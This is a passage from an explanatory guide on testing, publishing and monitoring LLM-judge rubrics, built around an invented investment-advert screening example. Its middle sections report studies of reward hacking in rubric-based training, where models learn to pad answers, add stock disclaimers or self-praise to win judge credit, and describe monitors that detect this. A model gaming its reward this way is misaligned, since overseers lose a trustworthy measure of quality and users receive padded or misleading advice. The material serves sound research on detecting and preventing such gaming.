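Adding a disclaimer doesn't change what an advert means, so a changed verdict is an error. A changed verdict is harder to assess when the added cue makes a claim, because the judge may be right to clear an item because of its caption, as the dermatology post showed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a paper on testing software by altering its inputs, warns that such edits can accidentally change the meaning, so a different output isn't always a fault.

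The clause audit already checks whether the item would do less harm if the claim were true. If it wouldn't, as when a fraudulent advert calls itself a course, every verdict that changes to "safe" when the claim is added is an error.

If the claim would reduce the harm, the tester needs two versions of the item with identical advert text, one in which the claim passes an outside check and one in which it fails. The claim may change the verdict in the first version but not in the second. The counterfactual checks in money-laundering triage similarly change one fact to test whether the recommendation changes accordingly. A rubric with no outside check will give both versions the same verdict because their text is identical.

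People should then label the flipped items without knowing which ones flipped or what the test is for. The second annotator in *Style Over Substance* labeled 40 items this way. Annotators should label the original and altered versions separately, and the tester should mix in items that didn't flip, because annotators who see only flips may guess the purpose. If the annotators think the addition made the item harmless, the tester should remove that pair from the flip rate and keep it as an example for the clause.

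### A test of two defences

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges are "cue-invariant", meaning that their verdicts and explanations stay the same when irrelevant information changes. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared 1,000 pairs of summaries, choosing one or calling a tie. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92.

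The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels in five ways:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software. (The second label was wrong when a language model had written both.)
- **Flip:** the same labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** official-looking labels with no relevant information.
- **Reveal-After:** the swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

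The experiment compared a plain request for a verdict with two defences. With structured reasoning, the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. With Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations, the notes were locked, and the judge then scored the summaries from the notes alone. The table gives the share of pairs in which judges chose summary 1, as a range from the lowest share for any judge to the highest.

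| Labels | Plain request | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 46–55% | 10–21% | 3–9% |
| Truth | 75–100% | 66–92% | 4–9% |
| Placebo | 23–100% | 13–88% | 4–10% |

With Proof-Before-Preference, labels made almost no difference. The judges also revised only 5–22% of their verdicts in the Reveal-After test, compared with 76–85% for the other two methods. Structured reasoning produced many ties without labels, but most of them disappeared when labels were present.

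Structured reasoning did worse than the plain request when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. With structured reasoning, padding moved 9–14% of verdicts towards the padded summary, compared with 4–11% with the plain request and at most 2% with Proof-Before-Preference. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency gave the judge a reason to reward a confident tone. A rubric author who only adds a list of criteria may therefore make the problem worse. The result for locked notes supports recording the evidence of harm before considering any excuse.

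The size of the improvement is less certain. Proof-Before-Preference produced ties on 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs. A tie was nearly always the right answer for these summaries, so the counts don't show whether the method would still detect a real difference. The plain request never produced a tie, which can make even a slight bias look large. The study gives no confidence intervals. Its main text describes the Flip result as little movement towards the misleading labels, but its appendix describes it as strong attraction to them. Nobody has shown that the method has the same effect on yes-or-no verdicts about harm.

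### Harmless items with genuine excuses

A judge that flags everything would have a flip rate of zero. The harmless half of the test set prevents such a judge from passing, but only if the items are difficult. An author testing a rubric for investment fraud would learn very little from adverts for garden furniture.

*HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, includes harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Some deny a hateful statement, some quote one in order to criticise it, and others contain reclaimed slurs. The detectors it tested labelled most of the denials and criticisms as hateful. A similar set for investment adverts could include a newspaper's warning that quotes a fraudulent promise, an advert from a registered firm with a real deadline, and an advert from an honest firm that is exempt from registration.

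The author should run the old and new rubrics on the same harmless items and compare the results with the McNemar test. Suppose that, out of 300 items, the new rubric flags 12 that the old one cleared and clears 3 that the old one flagged. The p-value is 0.035, so the new rubric has probably raised the false alarm rate, by about 3 percentage points. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how many missed cases the new rubric prevents and how quickly a person can correct a false alarm.

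Adding the cues to the harmless items is also worthwhile. Disclaimers and warnings made some judges stricter in earlier tests, and an honest firm shouldn't be flagged for including a warning that the law requires.

### Opponents who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of cues gives a lower limit on what a determined sender could achieve. *Style Over Substance* used one wording of each addition and didn't vary its length or position. A real sender can try several wordings, combine them, and keep whichever works.

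Biggio and colleagues recommend stating what the opponent wants, knows and can change, then repeating the test as the opponent becomes stronger. For a rubric, the first round could use one neutral cue, the second all the cues together, and the third a tester who has read the rubric and gets ten attempts at each item. The test should measure how quickly the flip rate rises between rounds. In the third round, an item counts as flipped if any attempt succeeds, so the tester should also submit the unaltered item ten times to see how often noise alone would clear it. The organisation should keep successful wording private.

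A rubric that catches old attacks may still miss new ones. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on two sets of harmful requests. The first set contained direct requests and familiar templates for getting around safety training, and the second hid requests inside complex but ordinary-looking tasks. Every model gave unsafe answers more often on the second set, from 1.9 to 8.4 times as often. The familiar templates had little effect on some models, and one model was safer with them than without. These figures are for models answering requests, so they don't measure how much worse a judge would do on new attacks, but a rubric tested only on old ones could have a similar gap. At least some of the harmful test items should be new and written by people who didn't draft the rubric.

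### Pass criteria and what to do after a failure

The author should set the limits before seeing any results. Weng and colleagues, for example, decided in advance that a 5-point rise above the noise floor would matter in practice. The limits below are suggestions for a test in which the judge correctly flags about 300 harmful items. An organisation would tighten or relax them depending on the harm involved.

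| Check | Suggested limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each cue, ordinary harms | No more than 8 flips in 300 | The true rate is then probably below 5% |
| Each cue, severe harms | No flips in 300 | The true rate is then probably below about 1% |
| All cues together | The same limits | Senders can combine cues |
| Repeats of the originals | No more than 1% of flagged items cleared per repeat | Senders can resubmit |
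| Harmless items with genuine excuses | No more than 2 points more false alarms than the current rubric | The rubric must not pass by flagging everything |

The disclaimer in the worked example fails, with 14 flips in 280. These limits count all flips, including those caused by noise, because a missed case does the same damage whatever caused it. If judging the originals a second time produces nearly as many flips as adding the cue does, the author should look for a more consistent judge before rewriting the clause.

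When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the fault to a line of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that a language model's failures can't be traced this way, but a rubric's author can still narrow down the cause by deleting the suspect clause and rerunning the test. If the flips disappear, the clause was responsible, and the author can give it 0 points, require a check or send those items to a person. If the flips remain, the judge is reacting to the item's text. Another warning in the rubric may not be enough in that case, so the author should ask a narrower question about harm, keep the sender's claims out of the first call, or try a different judge.

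Attaching each exemption to one specific harm may also help. Li and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for every request, in which each listed harm had its own exemptions. Their main judge agreed with human labels on 95% of 236 replies, up from 87% with a general safety prompt. The new rubrics were also much more detailed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the exemptions, and the comparison didn't test added signs of innocence.

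After any change, the rubric's author has to run the whole test again, including some items that weren't used in the revision. When Weng and colleagues added only irrelevant details to a rubric, such as version numbers and review notes, judges still changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts. A pass also applies only to the combination of judge and rubric that was tested. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four low-cost judges when Weng and colleagues reworded their first rubric, but the most affected when they reworded a second one.

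## When a model is trained to satisfy the rubric

Developers now use rubrics to train language models as well as to screen items. A tester with ten attempts at each item can find some of a rubric's weak points, and a model in training may get a million attempts.

Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so if the rubric gives points for a disclaimer, disclaimers become more common whether or not they help anyone. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

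### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Software can check the answer to a sum, but not whether medical advice is good. For questions like that, developers have a judge score the answer against a rubric written for the question, and they use the score as the reward.

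A common training method has the model write 16 answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four of the 16 happen to end by telling the reader to see a doctor, and the rubric gives points for that. Those four will tend to score above average, so the model will learn to write such endings more often.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

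R = [ Σ w·g (for w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (for w < 0) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Positive weights are for things the answer should contain, and negative weights are for faults. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for listing the common causes, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and −2 for a false medical claim. An accurate answer that lists the causes but doesn't mention a doctor scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that lists the causes, makes a false claim and ends with a stock sentence about seeing a doctor scores (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. The stock sentence more than makes up for the false claim, much as a disclaimer offset signs of fraud in the original advert rubric.

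### New credits that stronger judges rejected

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B judged its answers during training. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference and took no part in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Over five passes through the medical questions, with 16 answers per question in each pass, the judge scored about a million answers.

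Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had begun crediting since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected, giving more weight to criteria that counted for more. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

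Some of the rise may be noise, since random verdict changes make up a larger share of the new credits once the model stops improving. But noise alone wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

HealthBench, a separate test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, also suggests a real decline. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost part of that gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

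The team used GPT-5.4 to describe why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36%).** The criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge credited a claim or explanation that the answer only implied.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepted a related idea, or an answer on the right general topic.

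GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Screening rubrics can lead to the same errors. If a clause gives credit when "the registration number is real and belongs to the advertiser", a judge may give the credit after confirming only that the number is real. Splitting the clause into two questions makes that mistake easier to avoid and to spot.

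### Why a stronger judge doesn't repair the rubric

The panel also compared answers from before and after training with the stronger judge on medical questions. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

When the panel rated answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, its ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The raters were models, not people, and were instructed to pay special attention to false claims. Still, a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can't penalise a fault the rubric leaves out.

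Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They sorted 12,956 criteria into presence-based ones, which reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based ones, which reward it for avoiding a fault. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight, absence-based ones had 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither group had the rest.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
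|---|---|---|---|
| Facts or topics are present | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety advice or a disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style features are present | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Claims are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Forbidden content is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The imbalance arises because a rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should include but can't list every way an answer could mislead. As a result, added text can usually raise the reward and can seldom lower it. Under a monotone risk score, by contrast, added text can't improve the submitter's position.

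The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. Answers that met more absence-based criteria didn't tend to be longer. The study didn't test whether training another model on a more balanced rubric would fix the problem.

### What the study found about disclaimers

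Scores improved more on criteria for safety advice and disclaimers than on any other kind. One of these criteria requires that the answer "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". A model can meet it by ending every answer with the same sentence, whether the question is about a mild rash or a possible heart attack. That sentence could harm someone with heart attack symptoms, who should call an ambulance.

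Mahmoud and colleagues point out that stock disclaimers could satisfy such criteria, but they didn't count how many of the trained model's answers contained one. The rise from 25.6% to 60.4% could come partly from specific advice about when to see a doctor, which would be an improvement. The panel's safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, though other changes, such as the additional false claims, may have hidden a benefit from the added advice. On HealthBench questions, the share of such criteria that the model met rose from 45% to 56%, while the safety rating barely changed, from 5.11 to 5.14.

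Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, later listed this as "safety-presence exploitation". The survey relies on the study by Mahmoud and colleagues and adds no measurement of its own, so the name isn't further evidence that the behaviour occurs. Shan and Shao present their wider account of how models exploit a rubric's wording as a synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. It is plausible that training on such a rubric produces empty disclaimers, but Mahmoud and colleagues' study doesn't demonstrate it. A developer could test this by removing the disclaimers from a sample of a trained model's answers and asking doctors whether the advice had become worse.

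### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many preferences a model has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a known preference to the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The model trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

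They planted four preferences, one at a time, in training on two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions. The model, Qwen3-4B, exploited the preference in six of the eight runs. The table shows when the exploitation began and how the model then did on a separate benchmark for the same task, compared with a model trained without the bonus.

| Task | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Early odds ratio | Benchmark score | Score without the bonus |
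|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | A set format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in the rest. On each task, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. A likely reason is that training for good answers also strengthens features that tend to accompany them, so the model uses the feature and earns the bonus more often. Disclaimers may well be such a feature, since careful answers to health questions often include them, but the researchers didn't test them.

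After that, how fast a feature spread depended on how hard it was to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the set format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. In most runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began. In the format run, the frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, even when the researchers doubled the bonus. This agrees with the clause audit's emphasis on how hard a cue is to fake, but six runs with one small model can't establish a general rule.

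Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs, without the separate scores, and estimates when hacking began. It identified the hacking in all six runs, and the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, probably because a polite phrase looks normal until someone compares early answers with late ones. The comparison used only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

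As another warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues measure how much less likely the model is to write a rubric-guided answer when it can't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training.

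### Limiting what the judge sees

A judge that can work out the right answer may give credit for it even if the model's response never states it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent this when training models on questions about images.

Suppose the question asks what time the clock in a picture shows, and the correct answer is 4:35. A language model extracts the time given in the response, without seeing the picture or the correct answer. Ordinary software then compares the extracted time with 4:35. If the response never settles on a time, there is no answer to extract. For criteria that software can't check, such as whether an explanation matches a reference text, a judge sees the reference but not the picture.

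The researchers tested this on 1,000 faulty responses, 250 of each kind, and measured how often the system gave credit it shouldn't have.

| Faulty response | Limited evidence | Picture visible | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 18.7% | 22.4% |

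Accuracy on normal responses was about 95% in all three cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. The improvement is modest, and responses written to fool the judge still received 18% of the undeserved credit. But small differences can matter more in training than in a single test, because training reinforces an error each time it earns a reward.

The full method also sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, so good marks elsewhere can't make up for that failure. Models trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained only on whether the final answer was right. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the evidence.

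### Making faults count

An obvious response to an unbalanced rubric is to add criteria about faults. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same medical questions and the same small model. They measured how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | Preferred to the original model | Average length in characters |
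|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| With general criteria against padding and errors | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| With more weight on faults | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| With every sentence assessed | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The last method scores each sentence as well as the whole answer. A sentence counts as good only if it is factually correct and contributes enough to meeting the rubric. If three sentences make the same point, they share the credit for it, so repetition earns nothing. Precision P is the share of good sentences, recall R is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets, and one version of the reward is

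F = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer that meets 90% of the criteria but has only 10% good sentences gets a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while a simple average would give it 0.5. Padding therefore lowers the reward. If the rubric instead had a single criterion against padding, the model could make up for failing it by meeting the others.

The improvement was smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers 61.5% of the time, up from 38.6% with the ordinary rubric. The method also wouldn't necessarily remove stock disclaimers. If the rubric requires advice to see a doctor, a sentence giving that advice is correct and helps meet the rubric. The rubric's author would have to rewrite that criterion, for example to require that the answer state which symptoms need urgent care.

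*V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a stricter rule for visual questions, under which a confirmed fault cancels all other credit. This prevents the failure in the chest pain example, where a stock sentence offset a false claim. It also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, since one wrongly reported fault cancels a good answer's entire reward.

A criterion such as "well-organised" appears in many rubrics, so a model can earn the same points repeatedly by opening every answer with a tidy list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so such habits earn points less reliably.

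In the ordinary medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The training judge still scored the answers far higher than the stronger judge did, so this only reduces the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

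### What carries over to human submitters

The judge's errors carry over to training most directly. A judge that accepts half of a compound criterion, or credits something the text only implies, can do so whether a model or a fraudster wrote the text. Gaps in the rubric also carry over, and a stronger judge won't fill them in either case.

People find those weaknesses differently from a model in training, which gets a numerical score for every answer. An advertiser usually learns only whether the platform accepted the advert, and may lose the account after a few failures. But a person can start from an idea of what looks honest. Qwen3-4B never exploited the planted preference for blessings in the instruction task, perhaps because it rarely wrote blessings there. Someone who had read the rubric could have added one on the first attempt.

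Training can also change every part of an answer, so most of these results don't measure additive evasion. The studies reward helpful answers and don't screen for fraud or abuse, so their percentages are weak evidence of how many harmful adverts would get through.

Some of the remedies suit only training, where the developer controls the model as well as the rubric. A platform can't retrain its advertisers, and if it ignored a random half of the signs of fraud, some fraudulent adverts would pass by luck and others on resubmission. Penalising sentences that add nothing would be unfair to honest firms whose adverts must carry a legal warning. Splitting compound criteria, withholding evidence the judge doesn't need and refusing to let credits offset a serious fault work as well for screening as for training, and the drafting rules already include the last.

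A company that trains a model on a rubric should be especially careful about using that rubric to screen the model's outputs. The model has learned to satisfy both the rubric and the judge that applies it, so a high score is weak evidence that its answers are good. Another judge using the same rubric would catch some of the first judge's errors, but would still be limited by any gaps in the rubric. The company also needs people, or at least judges without the rubric, to compare the model's answers from before and after training.

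## Publishing, monitoring and revising the rubric

Many organisations prefer to keep their rubrics secret so that people can't exploit them. But secrecy rarely lasts, and it disadvantages honest people. Whether or not an organisation publishes its rubric, it has to keep checking for clauses that people have learned to exploit.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who knows which details a rubric rewards can add them. When Reddit made its code public, it withheld the part that disguises vote counts so that spam bots couldn't use it to manipulate ratings. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects this and similar arguments from police, tax authorities and companies.

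In the Kenyan experiment, revealing the formula hurt the standard rules much more than the robust ones. Secrecy therefore helps most with rules that are easiest to game, which are also the ones that most need rewriting.

Secrecy also tends to be temporary. A German campaign asked people to donate their credit records so that it could work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated people who told each other how a hidden rule had classified them, with 5% of the reports wrong. Within 100 reports, the rule was no more accurate than if everyone had known it from the start.

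### When secrecy makes decisions worse

A secret rule can also mislead people who should be accepted. If the school in the earlier example hides its requirement of 250 books, a deserving family with 150 may guess that 200 is enough, buy 50 more and still be turned away.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

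price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule − error rate when they respond to the rule itself

The loss can be large even when most people guess the threshold almost correctly. People who change their features usually do just enough to pass, so a small error can leave many of them just below it.

Suppose a rule gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases when everyone knows it, and hiding it changes the verdict in 12% of cases. At most 5% can change from wrong to right, because only 5% were wrong. At least 7% must change from right to wrong, so hiding the rule raises the error rate by at least 2 percentage points. In general, hiding a rule always reduces accuracy if it changes more than twice as many verdicts as the rule gets wrong when everyone knows it. If it changes fewer, it may help or hurt.

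The researchers tested this with 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who each saw some past decisions, guessed the rule and changed their applications to fit. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With the least information, roughly half of the qualified applicants were refused but would have passed had they known the rule. One applicant's original application would have been approved, but the applicant misjudged the rule from friends' refusals and made changes that led to a refusal.

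This loss occurs with rubric clauses that require honest people to do something to pass. For example, a firm needs to know that the website in its advert must match the one in the regulator's register, or it may fail the check because of an old link. It doesn't need to know that a disclaimer earns 0 points.

### Which clauses are safe to publish

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions all hold. The table applies them to three parts of the invented advert rubric.

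| Condition | Deduction for a disclaimer | Deduction for a registration that matches the register | Points for urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know | Yes | No | Yes |
| People can change it | Yes | Only by registering | Yes |
| Changing it is worth the cost | Yes, it costs nothing | Rarely for a fraudster | Often, though the advert loses some pressure |
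| Changing it doesn't make the person more deserving | Yes | Partly, since the regulator can then act | Mostly, since the fraud remains |

The disclaimer meets all four conditions, but the audit has already removed the deduction for it. The registration check doesn't meet them, so the platform can publish it in full. If the platform published the points for urgency, fraudsters would know to leave urgency out. An organisation that has audited its mitigating clauses therefore has little reason to hide them, though it has more reason to keep some of its signs of fraud secret.

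Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is a threat in only a narrow range of cases. This conclusion fits rubrics with verified cues much better than rubrics that rely on the sender's word. They expect false information to matter little, partly because decision-makers can often get their data from third parties. A bank can check an applicant's debts this way, but a judge screening an advert mostly reads what the sender wrote.

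They also point out that organisations can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide bias or poor rules. In their example, a software company screens job applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. The company could keep this rule secret, or it could switch to grades in software engineering courses, which are a better measure of skill and can't easily be faked. If it then publishes the new rule, some applicants may study harder.

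### Laws and public demands

Some organisations can't keep their rules entirely secret. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants some explanation for the decision. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. An organisation can probably meet requirements like these without publishing every point value, but it needs legal advice for each country and type of decision.

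Campaigners want platforms to be more open about automated moderation. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* says platforms have often refused to give details of their automated systems or made misleading statements about them. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, published by the digital-rights group EFF, call on companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias and let people appeal to a human moderator. According to leaked Meta documents they cite, systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure predates current AI judges, but it became public only because of the leak.

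These demands are about how a company uses automation and how people can challenge it. They don't include publishing the exact scores, so a compromise is possible.

### Publishing the rule but not how it is enforced

Tax authorities publish what people must declare but not how they choose which returns to audit. In the working draft *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, Cofone and Strandburg draw this distinction between baseline rules, which set out what people must do, and enforcement rules, which officials use to detect violations. Keeping a baseline rule secret makes little sense, because people can't follow a rule they don't know.

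An advertising platform could divide its rubric like this:

| Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|
| What the platform bans, with examples | The detailed signs it uses to detect a banned advert |
| Which excuses count and what evidence each requires | Point values and thresholds |
| That a language model applies the rules | The judge's exact prompt and version |
| That people check a random sample of cleared adverts | Which adverts are in the sample |
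| How to appeal | Wording that got past the judge in tests |

The withheld details should only help the platform detect violations. If an honest firm could fail because it didn't know something in the right-hand column, that item should be published in the left-hand column instead.

Another form of partial disclosure is to announce several possible rules and secretly choose one. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) describe a firm that says its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates have to prepare for both, which is easier for those who are already good at both. On artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, a single known rule was 88.4% accurate, while announcing three possible rules raised accuracy to 99.2%. Partial disclosure gave the highest accuracy, above both complete openness and complete secrecy.

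Varying the rule between adverts assumes that people change their behaviour only if they are sure to pass under every announced rule. A nervous job applicant may act that way, but a fraudster with 50 accounts can prepare for one rule and keep submitting until the platform uses it. Keeping point values and detection methods secret is therefore more useful than varying the rule.

### Logging and checking what the judge clears

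After release, the organisation needs to find out which excuses are letting harmful items through. A basic monitoring routine has four parts:

1. For every item, log the signs of harm, the mitigating cues, the score before and after any deductions, and the versions of the rubric and the judge.
2. Record which mitigating clause, if any, decided each clearance.
3. Have people review a random sample of cleared items every month.
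4. Track how often each cue appears, including cues that earn no points.

A clause was decisive in clearing an item if the item would have been flagged without it. In the original rubric, the registration deduction was decisive in clearing the fraudulent advert, because the disclaimer alone would not have cleared it.

Sometimes either of two clauses would lower the score enough on its own. The honest advert scored 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, and removing either deduction would still have left it below 5. The log should therefore also record the result when software removes all the deductions at once.

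If the judge weighs the excuses itself, the log can't show which clause was decisive. To find out, the organisation has to delete one clause at a time and rerun the judge on a sample of cleared items, as in the tests before release.

Reviewers of the monthly sample shouldn't know which clause cleared an item. A general sample may contain too few examples of a rare cue. If a cue appears in 8% of items, a sample of 500 includes only about 40 with that cue. Even if none of those 40 is harmful, the true rate of harmful items among those with the cue could still be about 7%. The organisation should review extra items that the relevant clause cleared, but leave them out when it calculates the overall rate.

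### When a cue becomes more common

Suppose a rubric subtracts points from an investment advert's risk score if the advert promises refunds. Over six months, the share of adverts that promise refunds rises from 8% to 20%. Reviewers check 500 cleared adverts at the start and another 500 at the end. They find 5 harmful ones in the first sample (1%) and 20 in the second (4%).

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the 25 harmful adverts would have been equally likely to turn up in either sample, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about four times in a thousand. With samples of 100, the same percentages would mean 1 harmful advert in one sample and 4 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

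But the two increases may be unrelated. A new law might require honest firms to state their refund terms, or the platform's advert-building tool might have started suggesting the sentence. Harmful clearances could have risen because a new type of fraud appeared, the provider updated the judge, or the reviewers became stricter.

The first check is to separate the audited adverts by whether they have the cue. If the cue is as common among cleared adverts as among all adverts, the second sample has about 100 with it and 400 without. The same total of 20 harmful adverts could then come about in very different ways:

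| Possible result | Harmful, with the cue | Harmful, without the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has risen only among adverts with the cue | 16 of 100 (16%) | 4 of 400 (1%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Harm has risen equally in both groups | 4 of 100 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

The second result would suggest a general cause. The organisation could rerun the judge on adverts from six months ago to see whether its verdicts have changed. It could also ask current reviewers to relabel some of those adverts without seeing the old labels.

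The first result strongly suggests that the refund clause is at fault, but doesn't prove it. A group of fraudsters might use a template that includes a refund promise, while the judge clears their adverts because the rubric lacks the right sign of fraud. Deleting the refund promise from the 16 harmful adverts and having the judge assess them again would settle the question. The judge should also reassess the unaltered adverts to measure how much its verdicts vary by chance.

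If the judge flags 13 of the 16 with the clause suspended, but only 1 with it in place, the judge was clearing most of them because of the refund promise. If it still clears nearly all of them, suspending the clause won't help, and the author needs to add the missing sign of fraud to the rubric.

### Deciding when to suspend a clause

The organisation should set the suspension level before a problem appears. A reasonable level depends on the damage from each kind of mistake. Let p be the harmful share of the items that the clause decided, H the harm from missing one of them, and C the cost of holding an honest item for review. Suspension is worthwhile if

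p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If a missed fraud does 24 times as much damage as delaying an honest advert, the level is 1/25, or 4%. The level would be lower for more serious harms, and a single confirmed case might be enough.

This 4% level applies only to adverts that would have been flagged without the clause, because suspending the clause doesn't affect the others. Suppose the log shows that 100 adverts with the cue were cleared, and that 40 of them, including all 13 harmful ones, were cleared only because of the refund clause. The harmful share is then 13/40, or about 33%, which is far above 4%. Suspending the clause would delay 27 honest adverts for every 13 harmful ones it stopped.

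When a cue becomes more common, the organisation should audit more clearances. For instance, it might review 200 extra whenever a cue becomes twice as common as it was three months earlier. It shouldn't suspend a clause because of the rise alone, since honest firms may be responsible.

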